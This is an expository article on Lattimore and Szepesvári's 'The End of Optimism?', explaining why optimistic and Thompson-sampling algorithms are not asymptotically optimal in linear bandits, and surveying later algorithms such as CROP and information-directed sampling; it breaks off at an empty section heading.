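# Lattimore and Szepesvári's "The End of Optimism?": why optimism and Thompson sampling are not asymptotically optimal in linear bandits

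## Linear bandits, regret and the two standard ways to explore

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, receives a noisy reward, and tries to make the total reward as large as possible. In *The End of Optimism?* (2016), Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári found the smallest long-run loss that a dependable learner can achieve when a linear rule connects the rewards of the options. They also showed that the two standard ways of exploring, optimism and Thompson sampling, can exceed this minimum loss by an arbitrarily large factor, because the best strategy keeps choosing an option it already knows to be bad when that option is informative.

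"The End of Optimism?" appeared online in October 2016 and the following April at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. It shows that optimism and Thompson sampling are not asymptotically optimal in linear bandits. In the published abstract, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2017) call this "a disturbing result" because people use both methods well beyond this simple setting, for example in reinforcement learning.

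### The bandit problem

Research on bandit problems began in 1933, when William Thompson objected to clinical trials that keep assigning patients to treatments without reacting to how the patients are doing. The name comes from the 1950s, when psychologists used a machine with two levers to study how people learn. They named it after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", which is why an option is called an arm.

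*Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook, illustrates the difficulty with a small example. A player has pulled each of two levers five times. The left one paid $10 twice and the right one paid $10 once, so the averages are $4 and $2 per pull. Ten pulls remain. The left lever looks better, but five pulls of each is little evidence, and a player who never pulls the right lever again will never find out whether its low average was bad luck. If the right lever really is worse, though, each pull of it earns less on average than a pull of the left. Every bandit algorithm has to determine how often to pull a lever that looks worse in order to learn more about it.

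### The linear model

In a linear bandit each arm is a known vector. The learner has a finite set A of k such vectors in d dimensions, each of length at most 1, and there is a parameter vector θ that the learner never sees. Choosing arm A_t in round t yields the reward

Y_t = ⟨A_t, θ⟩ + η_t

where ⟨A_t, θ⟩ is the inner product (multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results) and η_t is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Lattimore and Szepesvári assume that the arms span all d dimensions. This costs nothing, because otherwise one can change coordinates and drop the dimensions that no arm touches.

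The mean reward of arm x is ⟨x, θ⟩. Its gap, Δ_x, is the difference between the best arm's mean and its own. Regret is the expected reward that the learner loses over n rounds by not always choosing the best arm:

R(n) = Σ Δ_x · N_x(n)

Here N_x(n) is the expected number of times the learner chooses x, and the sum runs over all arms. For example, forty pulls of an arm with gap 0.5 add 20 to the regret. The regret is zero only if the learner plays a best arm in every round.

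In a linear bandit, pulling one arm can give the learner information about another. Suppose there are two dimensions, the arms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), and θ is (0.5, 0.3). The mean rewards are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.48. A learner who pulls only the first two arms can estimate both coordinates of θ, and can multiply their sum by 0.6 to estimate the third arm's mean. After 100 pulls of each, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.085, compared with 0.1 after 100 pulls of the third arm. The learner can therefore estimate an arm's mean well without ever pulling it. Even with thousands of arms in two dimensions, pulling two well-chosen ones would be enough to estimate every arm's mean.

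The classical bandit problem is the special case in which the arms are independent, so pulling one gives no information about the others. For example, if the arms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each coordinate of θ is the mean of one arm and doesn't affect the means of the other two. Most of the field's intuitions come from this case.

In the linear case, the arms with high mean rewards also need not be the most informative ones. In the example above, the second arm has the lowest mean of the three, but it directly measures the second coordinate of θ. The learner needs that coordinate to decide between the other two arms, whose means differ by only 0.02.

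### Optimism

An optimistic learner chooses the action that looks best under the most favourable hypothesis still considered plausible. With independent arms the usual form is the upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB. For each arm it computes the average reward so far and adds a bonus,

√(2 log(1/δ) / T)

where T is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm and δ is a small error probability, something like 1/n. It then plays the arm with the highest total. An arm can score highly because it has paid well or because the learner has hardly tried it.

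The best arm's score is almost always above its true mean, so the learner chooses a worse arm only while that arm's score is even higher. Each pull shrinks the worse arm's bonus. After roughly 2 log n / Δ² pulls, the bonus falls below the gap Δ and the learner stops choosing that arm. Each of those pulls adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about (2/Δ) log n. For a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, that is about 1,840 pulls and a regret of 184.

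For linear bandits the same idea takes a little more machinery:

1. Fit an estimate θ̂ to all the rewards so far by least squares.
2. Draw a confidence set around it, containing every vector that the data have not yet made implausible. The standard choice is an ellipsoid: all vectors v for which (θ̂ − v)ᵀ G (θ̂ − v) ≤ α log n, where α is a constant and G is the sum of the matrices A_s A_sᵀ over past rounds.
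3. For each arm, find the highest mean reward that any vector in the set would give it.
4. Play the arm for which that figure is largest.

The matrix G records how much the learner has explored in each direction, and the ellipsoid is narrow in directions explored a lot and long in those explored little. With this ellipsoid as the confidence set, as in the algorithms called LinUCB and OFUL, the score of arm x is ⟨x, θ̂⟩ + √(α log n · xᵀG⁻¹x), which is again an estimate plus a bonus. If the arms are independent, xᵀG⁻¹x is 1/T, and the bonus has the same form as in ordinary UCB.

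The bonus measures how unsure the learner is about the reward of x. The score ignores what playing x would reveal about the other arms. This is harmless when the arms are independent, because playing one arm then reveals nothing about the others.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933, acts on a random hypothesis instead of the most favourable one. The learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses about the rewards, and updates it after each observed reward to get a posterior. In each round it draws one hypothesis from the posterior and plays the arm that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It therefore plays each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best.

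Thompson sampling for linear bandits usually starts from a nearly flat Gaussian prior, so the learner draws a vector from a Gaussian centred on θ̂ with covariance αG⁻¹ and plays the arm with the largest inner product with that vector. One attraction is that this is easy to compute, whereas LinUCB has to search over the arms and the confidence set together, which is often intractable when the set of arms is very large or continuous.

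With independent arms, Thompson sampling works for much the same reason as UCB. An arm with few pulls has a wide posterior, so a sample from it is occasionally high enough for the arm to be pulled again, and each pull narrows the posterior. Thompson sampling often does better in practice than plain UCB, though refined variants of UCB can beat it. In one simulation in Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook, with two Gaussian arms, a gap of 0.2 and 2,000 rounds, Thompson sampling had an average regret of 29.9, compared with 23.8 for the UCB variant AdaUCB, and its regret varied much more from run to run.

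The two methods are closely related. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) lists linear Thompson sampling alongside LinUCB as an algorithm based on optimism. This description is loose, since a random draw can just as well be pessimistic, but both methods choose an arm for the reward that arm itself might bring.

### When optimism is safe

Lattimore and Szepesvári give a rule of thumb that optimism leads to reasonable algorithms when each action gives feedback about its own quality and no feedback about the value of any other action. Independent arms meet both conditions, but linear bandits meet only the first.

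Researchers already knew that optimism fails when the first condition breaks. The standard setting is partial monitoring, in which the learner may not observe the reward of the action it takes. Suppose a player calls heads or tails on a coin flip and loses 1 if the call is wrong, but is never told the result. A third action reveals the result for a fixed loss c, which is more than 1/2. Whatever the coin's bias, calling the likelier side loses at most 1/2 on average, so the third action is never the best one. An optimistic player therefore never takes it and learns nothing, and in the bad cases its regret grows by a fixed amount per round. A player who takes the third action often enough can hold the regret to the order of n^(2/3).

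It came as a surprise that optimism and Thompson sampling are not asymptotically optimal in linear bandits, which Lattimore and Szepesvári describe as "only barely more complicated than finite-armed bandits". In a game that hides its payoffs, such a failure could be attributed to the unusual feedback, but in a linear bandit the learner sees the reward of every arm it plays.

### Worst-case regret and long-run regret

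Both methods come with good guarantees for linear bandits, so it matters what kind of guarantee is at stake.

Worst-case regret is a strategy's regret over n rounds on the hardest problem of a given type. With k independent arms whose gaps are at most 1, no strategy can guarantee less than a constant times √(kn), and UCB comes within a factor of about √(log n) of that. For linear bandits, LinUCB guarantees regret of order d√n log n, and for some sets of arms, such as the corners of a hypercube, no strategy can guarantee a lower order than d√n. Thompson sampling matches LinUCB's guarantee on average over problems drawn from the prior. For a fixed θ, the known guarantee for a standard version is worse by a factor of √d. By the worst-case standard, LinUCB and Thompson sampling are both quite close to optimal.

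But the hardest problem changes with n. Its gaps shrink as n grows, and for k independent arms they are of the order of √(k/n), which is small enough that the learner can barely tell the arms apart in n rounds. A worst-case analysis therefore doesn't describe how regret grows with n on a fixed problem.

To study long-run regret, we fix θ and let n grow. The regret of a good strategy then grows like a constant times log n, so we compare strategies by this constant, called the regret constant.

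An algorithm can do well by one standard and poorly by the other. For independent arms, an algorithm called MOSS is optimal in the worst case, up to a constant factor. The textbook gives a problem with k arms and k³ rounds, in which one arm falls short of the best by only 1/k and all the others fall short by 1. On this problem, UCB's regret is of order k log k, while MOSS's is of order k².

Long-run analysis leaves out every term that grows more slowly than log n, and in a real application those terms may make up most of the regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári say that the ideal would be guarantees for each problem at each finite n, and they defend long-run analysis as a useful first step towards them.

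### Consistency and the Lai–Robbins bound

The smallest possible regret on one fixed problem is a meaningful target only if the strategies are restricted. A strategy that always plays the first arm has zero regret on problems where that arm is best, which no sensible learner can match, but it loses a fixed amount in every round on all other problems. If strategies like this were allowed, the smallest achievable regret would be zero on every problem, because one of them always plays that problem's best arm.

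The usual remedy is to consider only consistent strategies. A strategy is consistent if, for every θ, its regret grows more slowly than any positive power of n, even n^0.01. This definition allows logarithmic regret but excludes always playing the first arm, unless that arm is best for every possible θ.

Consistency is a weak requirement. A consistent strategy may play the first arm for the first 10^100 rounds, so a lower bound that assumes only consistency implies nothing about the regret at any particular finite n.

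For independent arms Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins settled the question in 1985. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the regret of any consistent strategy, divided by log n, is in the long run at least

Σ 2/Δ_x

where the sum runs over the suboptimal arms. The reasoning is about evidence. To stay consistent, the learner has to rule out the possibility that a bad-looking arm is really the best one, and doing so reliably enough takes about log n units of evidence. Each pull of an arm with gap Δ supplies Δ²/2 units on average (the relative entropy between two Gaussians whose means differ by Δ). So the learner needs about 2 log n / Δ² pulls at a cost of Δ each, which is the same figure that came out of UCB's bonus above.

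UCB attains this bound with a careful choice of δ, and so does Thompson sampling with a suitable Gaussian prior. Strategies that explore first and then commit to one arm do not. Even with the best tuning, their regret on standard Gaussian problems has twice the optimal constant.

A learner can run ordinary UCB on a linear bandit by treating the arms as unrelated. The regret constant is then the same sum of 2/Δ_x, with one term for every suboptimal arm. Suppose there are 1,000 arms in two dimensions and all but the best have a gap of 0.5. The constant is 999 × 4, or 3,996, even though two arms would be enough to estimate θ. Lattimore and Szepesvári call this dependence on the number of arms "very undesirable", and their lower bound replaces the sum with a quantity, c(A, θ), that takes into account that a single pull can give information about many arms.

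## The smallest achievable regret and the three-arm counterexample

The quantity c(A, θ) is the price of the cheapest exploration plan that rules out every rival to the best arm. A plan assigns each arm x a number α(x) ≥ 0, and a learner who follows it pulls x about α(x) log n times in n rounds, at a cost of α(x)Δ_x log n in regret. The matrix

H(α) = Σ α(x) xxᵀ

is the matrix G from the confidence ellipsoid, divided by log n. The value of c(A, θ) is the solution of an optimization problem:

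minimize Σ α(x)Δ_x

subject to ‖x‖²_{H(α)⁻¹} ≤ Δ_x²/2 for every suboptimal arm x

Here ‖x‖²_{H(α)⁻¹} is short for xᵀH(α)⁻¹x. Dividing it by log n gives the variance of the least-squares estimate of x's mean once the learner has carried out the plan. The constraint requires the gap of x to be at least √(2 log n) standard errors wide. A Gaussian estimate is too high by that much with probability at most 1/n, so the learner has to estimate each bad arm's mean precisely enough that the probability of mistaking it for the best arm is only about 1/n.

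The learner can satisfy the constraint for x without pulling x, since pulls of other arms can also shrink the variance. Pulls of the best arm add no regret, so a plan can include any number of them.

With independent arms, ‖x‖²_{H(α)⁻¹} is 1/α(x), and the smallest regret any plan can have is exactly the Lai–Robbins sum. When arms share information, the regret can be far lower. For the 1,000 arms in two dimensions with gaps of 0.5, the sum was 3,996. By Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem on experimental design, 16 log n well-chosen pulls satisfy all 999 constraints at once. Each pull adds at most 0.5 to the regret, so c(A, θ) is at most 8.

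### The lower bound

Theorem 1 of Lattimore and Szepesvári concerns the information that a consistent strategy has to gather. Let Ḡ_n be the expected value of G after n rounds, and suppose that a single arm is best. Then for every suboptimal arm x,

lim sup log(n) · ‖x‖²_{Ḡ_n⁻¹} ≤ Δ_x²/2

as n grows. So every consistent strategy must, in the long run, meet the same constraints as the plan. Corollary 2 turns this into a bound on regret: in the long run, R(n)/log n is at least c(A, θ).

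The 2016 text of the corollary states its lower bound on regret with a lim sup, which would allow R(n)/log n to fall below c(A, θ) by a fixed amount infinitely often, as long as it kept coming back up. The appendix proves a stronger version with a lim inf, so for any number smaller than c(A, θ), the ratio eventually stays above that number. Later statements of the corollary use the stronger version.

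The proof compares two problems that the learner might be facing. Let x* be the best arm under θ and x some other arm, and choose an alternative parameter θ′ under which x beats x* by a tiny amount η. A learner who faces θ should play x* almost all the time, and a learner who faces θ′ should not. The same strategy can do both only if the rewards look different in the two cases. The relative entropy between the two possible histories measures how different they look:

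D = ½ ‖θ − θ′‖²_{Ḡ_n} = ½ E[Σ ⟨A_t, θ − θ′⟩²]

Each pull adds evidence equal to half the squared difference between the arm's means under the two parameters. This is the same measure of evidence as in the Lai–Robbins argument, but here a pull of any arm can contribute.

Now take the event that the learner plays x* in fewer than half of the rounds. Under θ this is expensive, because at least half of the rounds then lose at least the smallest gap. Under θ′ the opposite event is expensive, because at least half of the rounds lose η. By a standard inequality, the probability of the event under θ plus the probability of its opposite under θ′ is at least ½e^(−D). When η is smaller than the smallest gap, it follows that the regrets on the two problems satisfy

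R(n) + R′(n) ≥ (nη/4) · e^(−D)

If D were only 0.9 log n, the right-hand side would be of order n^0.1, and the strategy would not be consistent on both problems. So D must be at least about log n.

What remains is to choose the θ′ that is hardest to detect. Among all the parameters that put x ahead of x*, this is the one closest to θ when Ḡ_n measures the distance, and as η shrinks its D becomes

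Δ_x² / (2‖x − x*‖²_{Ḡ_n⁻¹})

Requiring this to be at least log n gives the theorem, except with x − x* in place of x. The two versions agree in the limit because a consistent learner plays x* in almost every round and so estimates its mean almost exactly. The hardest θ′ changes with n, but consistency concerns one fixed parameter at a time, so the proof chooses θ′ from a limit of the matrices Ḡ_n⁻¹, rescaled to a common size.

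### Three arms in two dimensions

The counterexample needs only two dimensions. Write a for the constant in the optimist's confidence ellipsoid, so that its squared radius is a log n. (This is the α of the LinUCB formula; α(x) now stands for pulls.) The arms are

e1 = (1, 0), e2 = (0, 1), x = (1 − ε, 8aε)

and θ = e1. Marta Soare and colleagues had used a similar example in 2014 for a neighbouring problem, finding the best arm when regret doesn't matter.

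With ε = 0.0001 and a = 2, which matches the ordinary UCB bonus for δ = 1/n, the third arm is x = (0.9999, 0.0016). The mean rewards of e1, e2 and x are 1, 0 and 0.9999, so e1 is best, x is almost as good, and e2 is much worse.

The learner plays e1 nearly all the time and soon has an accurate estimate of the first coordinate of θ. If the second coordinate were v instead of 0, the mean of x would be 0.9999 + 0.0016v, which exceeds 1 when v is greater than 1/16. The learner therefore has to rule out v = 1/16 to be sure that e1 beats x. This is much harder than ruling out v = 1, which is enough to be sure that e1 beats e2.

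The learner needs log n units of evidence against v = 1/16 in total, and can get them by pulling e2 or x. Pulling e2 measures the second coordinate directly. The mean of e2 would change by 1/16, so each pull gives (1/16)²/2 = 1/512 of a unit. The mean of x would change by only 0.0016/16 = 0.0001, so each pull gives 0.0001²/2 = 1/200,000,000 of a unit.

| Arm | Mean reward | Gap | Evidence per pull | Pulls needed if used alone | Resulting regret |
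|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | cannot supply it | – |
| e2 | 0 | 1 | 1/512 | 512 log n | 512 log n |
| x | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1/200,000,000 | 200,000,000 log n | 20,000 log n |

Each pull of e2 adds 10,000 times as much regret as a pull of x but provides 390,625 times as much evidence, so e2 provides about 39 times as much evidence per unit of regret. The best plan therefore uses e2 alone, and the optimal regret constant is 512.

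The optimization problem gives the same answer for general a and ε. As α(e1) grows without limit, H(α)⁻¹ approaches a matrix whose only nonzero entry is 1/s, in the bottom right corner, where

s = α(e2) + 64a²ε² α(x)

The constraint for e2 is then 1/s ≤ 1/2, or s ≥ 2. The constraint for x is 64a²ε²/s ≤ ε²/2, or s ≥ 128a², which is stricter for a = 2. With pulls and regret both measured in units of log n, the regret to minimize is α(e2) + ε α(x). Reaching s = 128a² with e2 alone gives a regret of 128a², which is 512 for a = 2. Reaching it with x alone takes 2/ε² pulls and gives a regret of 2/ε, which is 20,000 for ε = 0.0001. Using only e2 gives lower regret than using only x whenever ε is below 1/(64a²), which is 1/256 for a = 2.

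Without e2, the learner would have to play x, and the optimal constant would be 2/ε = 20,000. Adding e2, the worst arm, therefore reduces the constant by a factor of about 39. This can't happen with independent arms, because each extra suboptimal arm adds a positive term to the Lai–Robbins sum.

### What an optimist does with the three arms

An optimist gives up on e2 too early. As long as the confidence set contains the true θ, the score of e1 is at least 1, so the optimist plays e2 only if the score of e2 is also at least 1. The score of e2 is the largest second coordinate of any vector in the set. After T pulls of e2, the ellipsoid extends at most √(a log n / T) from its centre in that direction. The centre may itself be too high by the same amount, so the score of e2 is at most

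2√(a log n / T)

This drops below 1 once T exceeds 4a log n, after which the optimistic algorithm never plays e2 again. For a = 2, the limit is 8 log n pulls, while the optimal plan uses 512 log n.

Suppose the optimistic algorithm has made all 8 log n of those pulls and its estimate is accurate. The plausible values for the second coordinate then extend up to about ½. At ½, e2 has a mean of only ½, but x has a mean of 0.9999 + 0.0016 × ½ = 1.0007, which is above e1's mean of 1. The algorithm therefore plays x, although a pull of x gives almost no information about whether x is better than e1.

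If the optimist is consistent, Theorem 1 applies to it and it has to collect the full log n units of evidence somehow. The pulls of e2 supply at most 8/512 of them and cost 8 log n. The other 504/512 have to come from x, at 20,000 log n for the whole amount:

8 + (504/512) × 20,000 = 19,695.5

The optimist's regret constant is therefore at least about 19,700, about 38 times the optimal 512. This calculation does not apply to an optimist that is not consistent, but on some problem the regret of such an optimist is not o(n^p) for some p > 0, which is worse than logarithmic regret with a large constant.

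Ordinary UCB, which treats the three arms as unrelated, has a constant of 2/1 + 2/0.0001 = 20,002. The linear optimist can therefore improve on it by at most about 1.5 per cent in this example.

For general a and ε, the lower bound on the optimist's constant is

4a + (2 − 1/(16a))/ε

The second term grows without limit as ε shrinks, while the optimal constant stays at 128a², so optimism can be arbitrarily far from optimal. With a = 2 and ε = 0.000001, the constant for optimism is at least 1,968,758, more than 3,800 times the optimum. These figures describe long-run regret, and with gaps this small it takes billions of rounds to reach the long run.

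### The assumptions about the confidence set

For this argument, Lattimore and Szepesvári assume that the true θ lies outside the optimist's confidence set with probability of order 1/n in each round, and that the set lies inside an ellipsoid of squared radius a log n around the least-squares estimate. The first assumption keeps the score of e1 at 1 or more in all but a constant number of the n rounds on average, and these exceptions add nothing to the regret constant. The second assumption limits the score of e2.

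Some restriction of this kind is necessary, because without one any strategy could count as optimistic. A learner could make e2 the optimistic choice in any round by using a confidence set that contains only the vector (0, 1), under which e2 is the best arm. Requiring the set to contain the true θ isn't enough, because the learner could get the same result by adding the distant vector (0, 100) to a sensible ellipsoid.

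The abstract's claim that "no algorithm based on optimism" achieves the optimal rate should therefore be read as covering only optimistic algorithms with reasonably tight confidence sets. These include the standard ones, such as LinUCB and OFUL with the usual ellipsoid.

The third arm was chosen for a particular value of a, so a wider confidence set might solve the problem for these arms. An optimist with a = 128 could play e2 up to 4 × 128 log n = 512 log n times, so the argument above no longer shows that it falls short. But its larger confidence bonus would make it pull a bad independent arm about 128 log n / Δ² times, which is 64 times the Lai–Robbins number. It would also fail in the same way as before on a new third arm with 8 × 128 = 1,024 in place of 16. Letting a grow with n doesn't help either, because the pulls of a bad independent arm would then grow faster than log n.

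### Thompson sampling

Lattimore and Szepesvári's argument about Thompson sampling is informal. In the three-arm example, after T pulls of e2, the second coordinate of a posterior draw is roughly Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/T. The learner plays e2 only if that coordinate exceeds about 1, which has probability at most e^(−T/2). After 2 log n pulls, this probability is at most 1/n, so the expected number of further pulls of e2 in n rounds is only about one. Some versions of the algorithm inflate the posterior variance by a factor of a, which raises the number of pulls from 2 log n to 2a log n. For a = 2 that is 4 log n, still far short of 512 log n. Draws between 1/16 and 1 are much more common, and they lead the learner to play x.

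This calculation assumes that the posterior mean is exactly right. In reality it fluctuates, and its errors depend on which arms were chosen earlier. A full proof would have to control both effects, and there does not appear to be one in the literature for this example.

Later papers differ on what is known about Thompson sampling in linear bandits. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026) calls direct analogues of Thompson sampling "provably suboptimal in linear and combinatorial bandits". But *Minimum Empirical Divergence for Sub-Gaussian Linear Bandits* (Balagopalan and Jun, 2024), in a table of known guarantees for nine algorithms, lists linear Thompson sampling's regret on a fixed problem as "Unknown".

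*On the Suboptimality of Thompson Sampling in High Dimensions* (2021) proves a lower bound for a related setting, linear combinatorial bandits, in which each option is a bundle of components and its mean reward is the sum of its components' mean rewards. The proof uses two bundles with no component in common and shows that Thompson sampling's regret grows exponentially with the number of components. Playing one of these bundles gives no information about the other, so this failure has a different cause from the one in the three-arm example. The result is strong evidence that Thompson sampling can perform very badly with linear rewards, but it doesn't fill the gap in the informal argument.

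Boone and colleagues study episodic reinforcement learning, where the learner follows one policy (a rule for choosing actions) throughout each episode. They attribute the weakness of posterior sampling to its second step, in which the learner follows the policy that is best in the sampled model, because that policy may be a poor way to gather information. Their algorithm still samples a model but uses it only to decide when to explore. If the sampled model and the current estimate have different best policies, the learner follows a separate exploration policy, fixed in advance.

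If e2 were the exploration arm in the three-arm example, the learner would play it whenever a draw put the second coordinate above 1/16. By the same rough calculation as before, the chance of such a draw falls to 1/n after about 512 log n pulls of e2, which is the optimal number. But the learner would have to know beforehand that e2 is the right arm to explore with. Boone and colleagues likewise leave the adaptive choice of an exploration policy as the main open problem for their method.

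## Strategies that reach the optimum, and what they cost in finite time

The optimal exploration plan depends on the gaps, which the learner doesn't know. Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that a learner can still attain the constant c(A, θ) by estimating the gaps roughly and computing a plan from the estimates, so their lower bound is the best possible.

### The three-phase algorithm

The learner has to know the number of rounds n in advance. It then goes through up to three phases:

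1. In the warm-up, it picks d arms such that every other arm is a combination of them with coefficients between −1 and 1 (a barycentric spanner). It plays each of these arms √(log n) times, rounded up. For a million rounds, that is four times each.
2. In the success phase, it solves the optimization problem with the estimated gaps in place of the true ones. It plays each arm up to the number of pulls in the solution, with no limit on the arm that looks best.
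3. If the estimated mean of any arm drifts too far from its value at the end of the warm-up, the learner enters the recovery phase. It throws away all its data and runs ordinary UCB for the remaining rounds.

Theorem 10 states that if a single arm is best, this strategy's regret divided by log n is at most c(A, θ) in the long run.

The warm-up lasts only about d√(log n) rounds, which is negligible compared with log n, so it adds nothing to the constant multiplying log n in the regret. But it is long enough for the estimation error to tend to zero, roughly like (log n)^(−1/4), so the regret of the computed plan approaches that of the optimal one.

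The recovery phase doesn't affect the regret constant because it is rare. The learner enters it with probability at most 1/log n, and UCB's regret is of order log n, so the phase adds only a bounded amount to the expected regret. The learner might also stay in the success phase with a bad plan. Its estimates are moderately wrong with probability at most 1/log n, and the regret is then still of order log n. They are badly wrong with probability at most 1/n, and the learner may then incur regret in all n rounds. Both cases also add only a bounded amount to the expected regret, so they don't affect the regret constant either.

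To get the regret constant exactly right, Lattimore and Szepesvári needed a sharper confidence bound. The plan requires each gap to be at least √f standard errors wide, where f is chosen so that, with probability at least 1 − 1/n, the estimates of all arms stay within that distance of the truth in every round. The best earlier guarantee, from 2011, required f to be about 2d log n. Because the number of pulls in the plan is proportional to f, the regret constant would have been d times too large. Theorem 8 reduces f to about 2 log n, plus a term of order d log log n that becomes negligible relative to log n as n grows.

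### The finite-time objection

Lattimore and Szepesvári call their strategy "extraordinarily naive" and say their analysis is far from showing finite-time optimality. The proof requires the horizon n to be large enough that the error bound after the warm-up is at most a quarter of the smallest gap. If that gap is 0.1, n must have more than a million digits. The strategy may work well for much smaller n, but the theorem doesn't show this.

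The optimal plan can itself be a bad choice for realistic horizons, so a better algorithm would not remove the whole problem. In the three-arm example with ε = 0.0001, the plan pulls e2 512 log n times. Over a million rounds, those pulls add up to a regret of about 7,070. An optimistic algorithm with a = 2 pulls e2 at most about 110 times. Even if it plays x in all the remaining rounds, that adds only about 100, for a total regret of about 210. The optimistic algorithm has lower regret than the plan until n is above 90 million.

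Lattimore and Szepesvári defended long-run analysis as a historically useful guide to finite-time trade-offs, but qualified this three years later. They wrote with Hao in *Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit* (2020) that in many bandit models the asymptotic regret is also roughly optimal in finite time, but that linear bandits with changing sets of arms are an exception. They warned that algorithms designed for asymptotic regret may make "huge sacrifices in finite-time".

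Jun and Zhang (2020), in *Crush Optimism with Pessimism*, made the objection more precise. They considered an oracle that knows the true parameter and follows the optimal plan. In round t, it pulls any arm that has had no more than its planned share of log t pulls, or the best arm if there is none. This oracle is asymptotically optimal, but its worst-case regret grows linearly with n.

One example is the three-arm problem with x = (1 − ε, αε), for which the optimal constant is 2α² if ε is small enough. With n = 10,000, α = 100 and ε = 0.00005, the plan requires 20,000 log n pulls of e2, which is about 184,000, but there are only 10,000 rounds. The oracle therefore plays e2 in every round and has a regret of 10,000, whereas always playing x would give a regret of 0.5.

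When n is small, the oracle is still finding out which of two nearly equal arms is better when the rounds run out, so it never benefits from the answer. Jun and Zhang conclude that it "may not be the end of optimism", since UCB's worst-case regret grows only like √n, up to logarithmic factors. They write that all the asymptotically optimal algorithms they knew of shared the oracle's weakness, because none had a way to avoid the informative arm when n is small.

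### CROP: following the pessimistic hypothesis

Jun and Zhang's own algorithm, CROP, addresses a different source of finite-time regret, forced sampling. Many asymptotically optimal algorithms compute their plan from the hypothesis that best fits the data. Unrepresentative early rewards could leave such an algorithm permanently stuck on a wrong hypothesis, so it also plays every arm a slowly growing number of times. These extra plays add a lot of regret when there are many arms.

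CROP works with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which gives a mean reward for every arm. Jun and Zhang illustrate the idea with three hypotheses about five arms:

| Hypothesis | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| f2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0 |
| f3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A4 and A5 are bad under every hypothesis, but they are the best arms for telling the hypotheses apart. Suppose f3 is true but the early data fit f2 best. The optimal plan for f2 is to play A4, which separates f2 from f1. But f2 and f3 predict the same reward for A4, so the learner could keep playing it indefinitely without discovering the mistake.

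CROP instead follows the plan of the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis, the one whose best arm has the lowest mean. Here that is f3, and its plan is to play A5. If f3 is true, the rewards from A5 rule out f1 and f2. If f2 is true, they rule out f3, and CROP moves on to the plan for f2. Once all the plausible hypotheses agree on the best arm, CROP plays that arm. (The full algorithm has two further rules, for cases in which the pessimistic plan is not informative enough or in which plausible hypotheses agree on the best arm but have different plans.)

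CROP's regret is within a constant factor of the optimum in the long run, and it stays bounded on problems where playing the best arm alone is enough to rule out the alternatives. CROP can also have much lower regret than forced sampling. In one family of problems with K arms, Jun and Zhang estimate that forced sampling has regret of order K + log K · log n at best, while CROP's is of order (log K)² log n when the gaps are fixed.

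The theorem covers only finite sets of hypotheses, whereas θ in a linear bandit can be any vector. CROP also doesn't solve the oracle's problem in general. Jun and Zhang left open whether one algorithm can be asymptotically optimal and never do worse than UCB, whatever the class of hypotheses.

### Information-directed sampling

Information-directed sampling (IDS) avoids the oracle's linear worst-case regret in linear bandits. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced IDS in 2014 for learners with a prior. In *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (2020), Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues developed a version that needs no prior, is asymptotically optimal and has a good worst-case guarantee.

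In each exploration round, IDS chooses a probability for each arm so as to minimize the information ratio:

(expected estimated gap)² / (expected information gain)

and then draws an arm with these probabilities. The estimated gap of an arm is the highest upper confidence bound of any arm minus the arm's own estimated mean. The estimated gap of the best-looking arm is therefore not zero but some positive number δ, which shrinks as the learner becomes more certain.

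To calculate the information gain, the learner finds, for each rival of the best-looking arm, the parameter closest to its estimate under which that rival would be the best arm. It then calculates how much evidence a pull of each arm would give against this parameter, measured as in the lower bound. IDS averages this evidence over the rivals, giving most weight to those hardest to rule out. It also adds a bonus for arms whose means are uncertain, which matters mainly in early rounds.

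The ratio shows why IDS keeps playing an informative bad arm. Suppose that δ is already small and that the learner plays some arm with probability p and the best-looking arm otherwise. Let Δ be the first arm's gap and I its information gain, and suppose that the best-looking arm supplies no useful information. The ratio is then

(δ + pΔ)² / (pI)

which is smallest at p = δ/Δ, where it equals 4δ · Δ/I. To minimize it, IDS has to pick the arm with the lowest Δ/I, that is, the lowest regret per unit of evidence. In the three-arm example this is 512 for e2 and 20,000 for x, so IDS picks e2. It plays e2 with probability δ/Δ, and e2's gap is 1, so when δ is 0.01 it plays e2 in about one exploration round in a hundred. An optimist would have stopped playing it.

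IDS stops exploring once it has about log t units of evidence against every rival. It then plays the arm that looks best and ignores the rewards until t has grown enough to require more evidence. Ignoring these rewards keeps the data set small, so Kirschner and colleagues can use the older confidence bound without incurring the extra factor of d in the long run.

They prove three bounds on the regret:

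- In the worst case it is of order d√n log n, the same as the best known bound for LinUCB.
- On a problem with smallest gap Δ_min, it is at most of order d³(log n)²/Δ_min.
- In the long run, regret divided by log n converges to c(A, θ).

The worst-case bound holds because IDS can always play the arm that an optimistic algorithm would choose, which has an information ratio of at most 2. IDS minimizes this ratio, so its own ratio is also at most 2. The total information gain G over n rounds is at most of order d²(log n)², and the regret is at most of order √(2nG). The oracle's linear regret therefore comes from following the optimal plan from the first round, which an asymptotically optimal algorithm doesn't have to do.

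The long-run result gives little information about regret at moderate horizons, because the lower-order terms it omits depend exponentially, in the proof, on quantities such as 1/Δ_min. The result also assumes that there is a single, nonzero best arm and that θ lies in a known bounded set.

### Changing sets of arms

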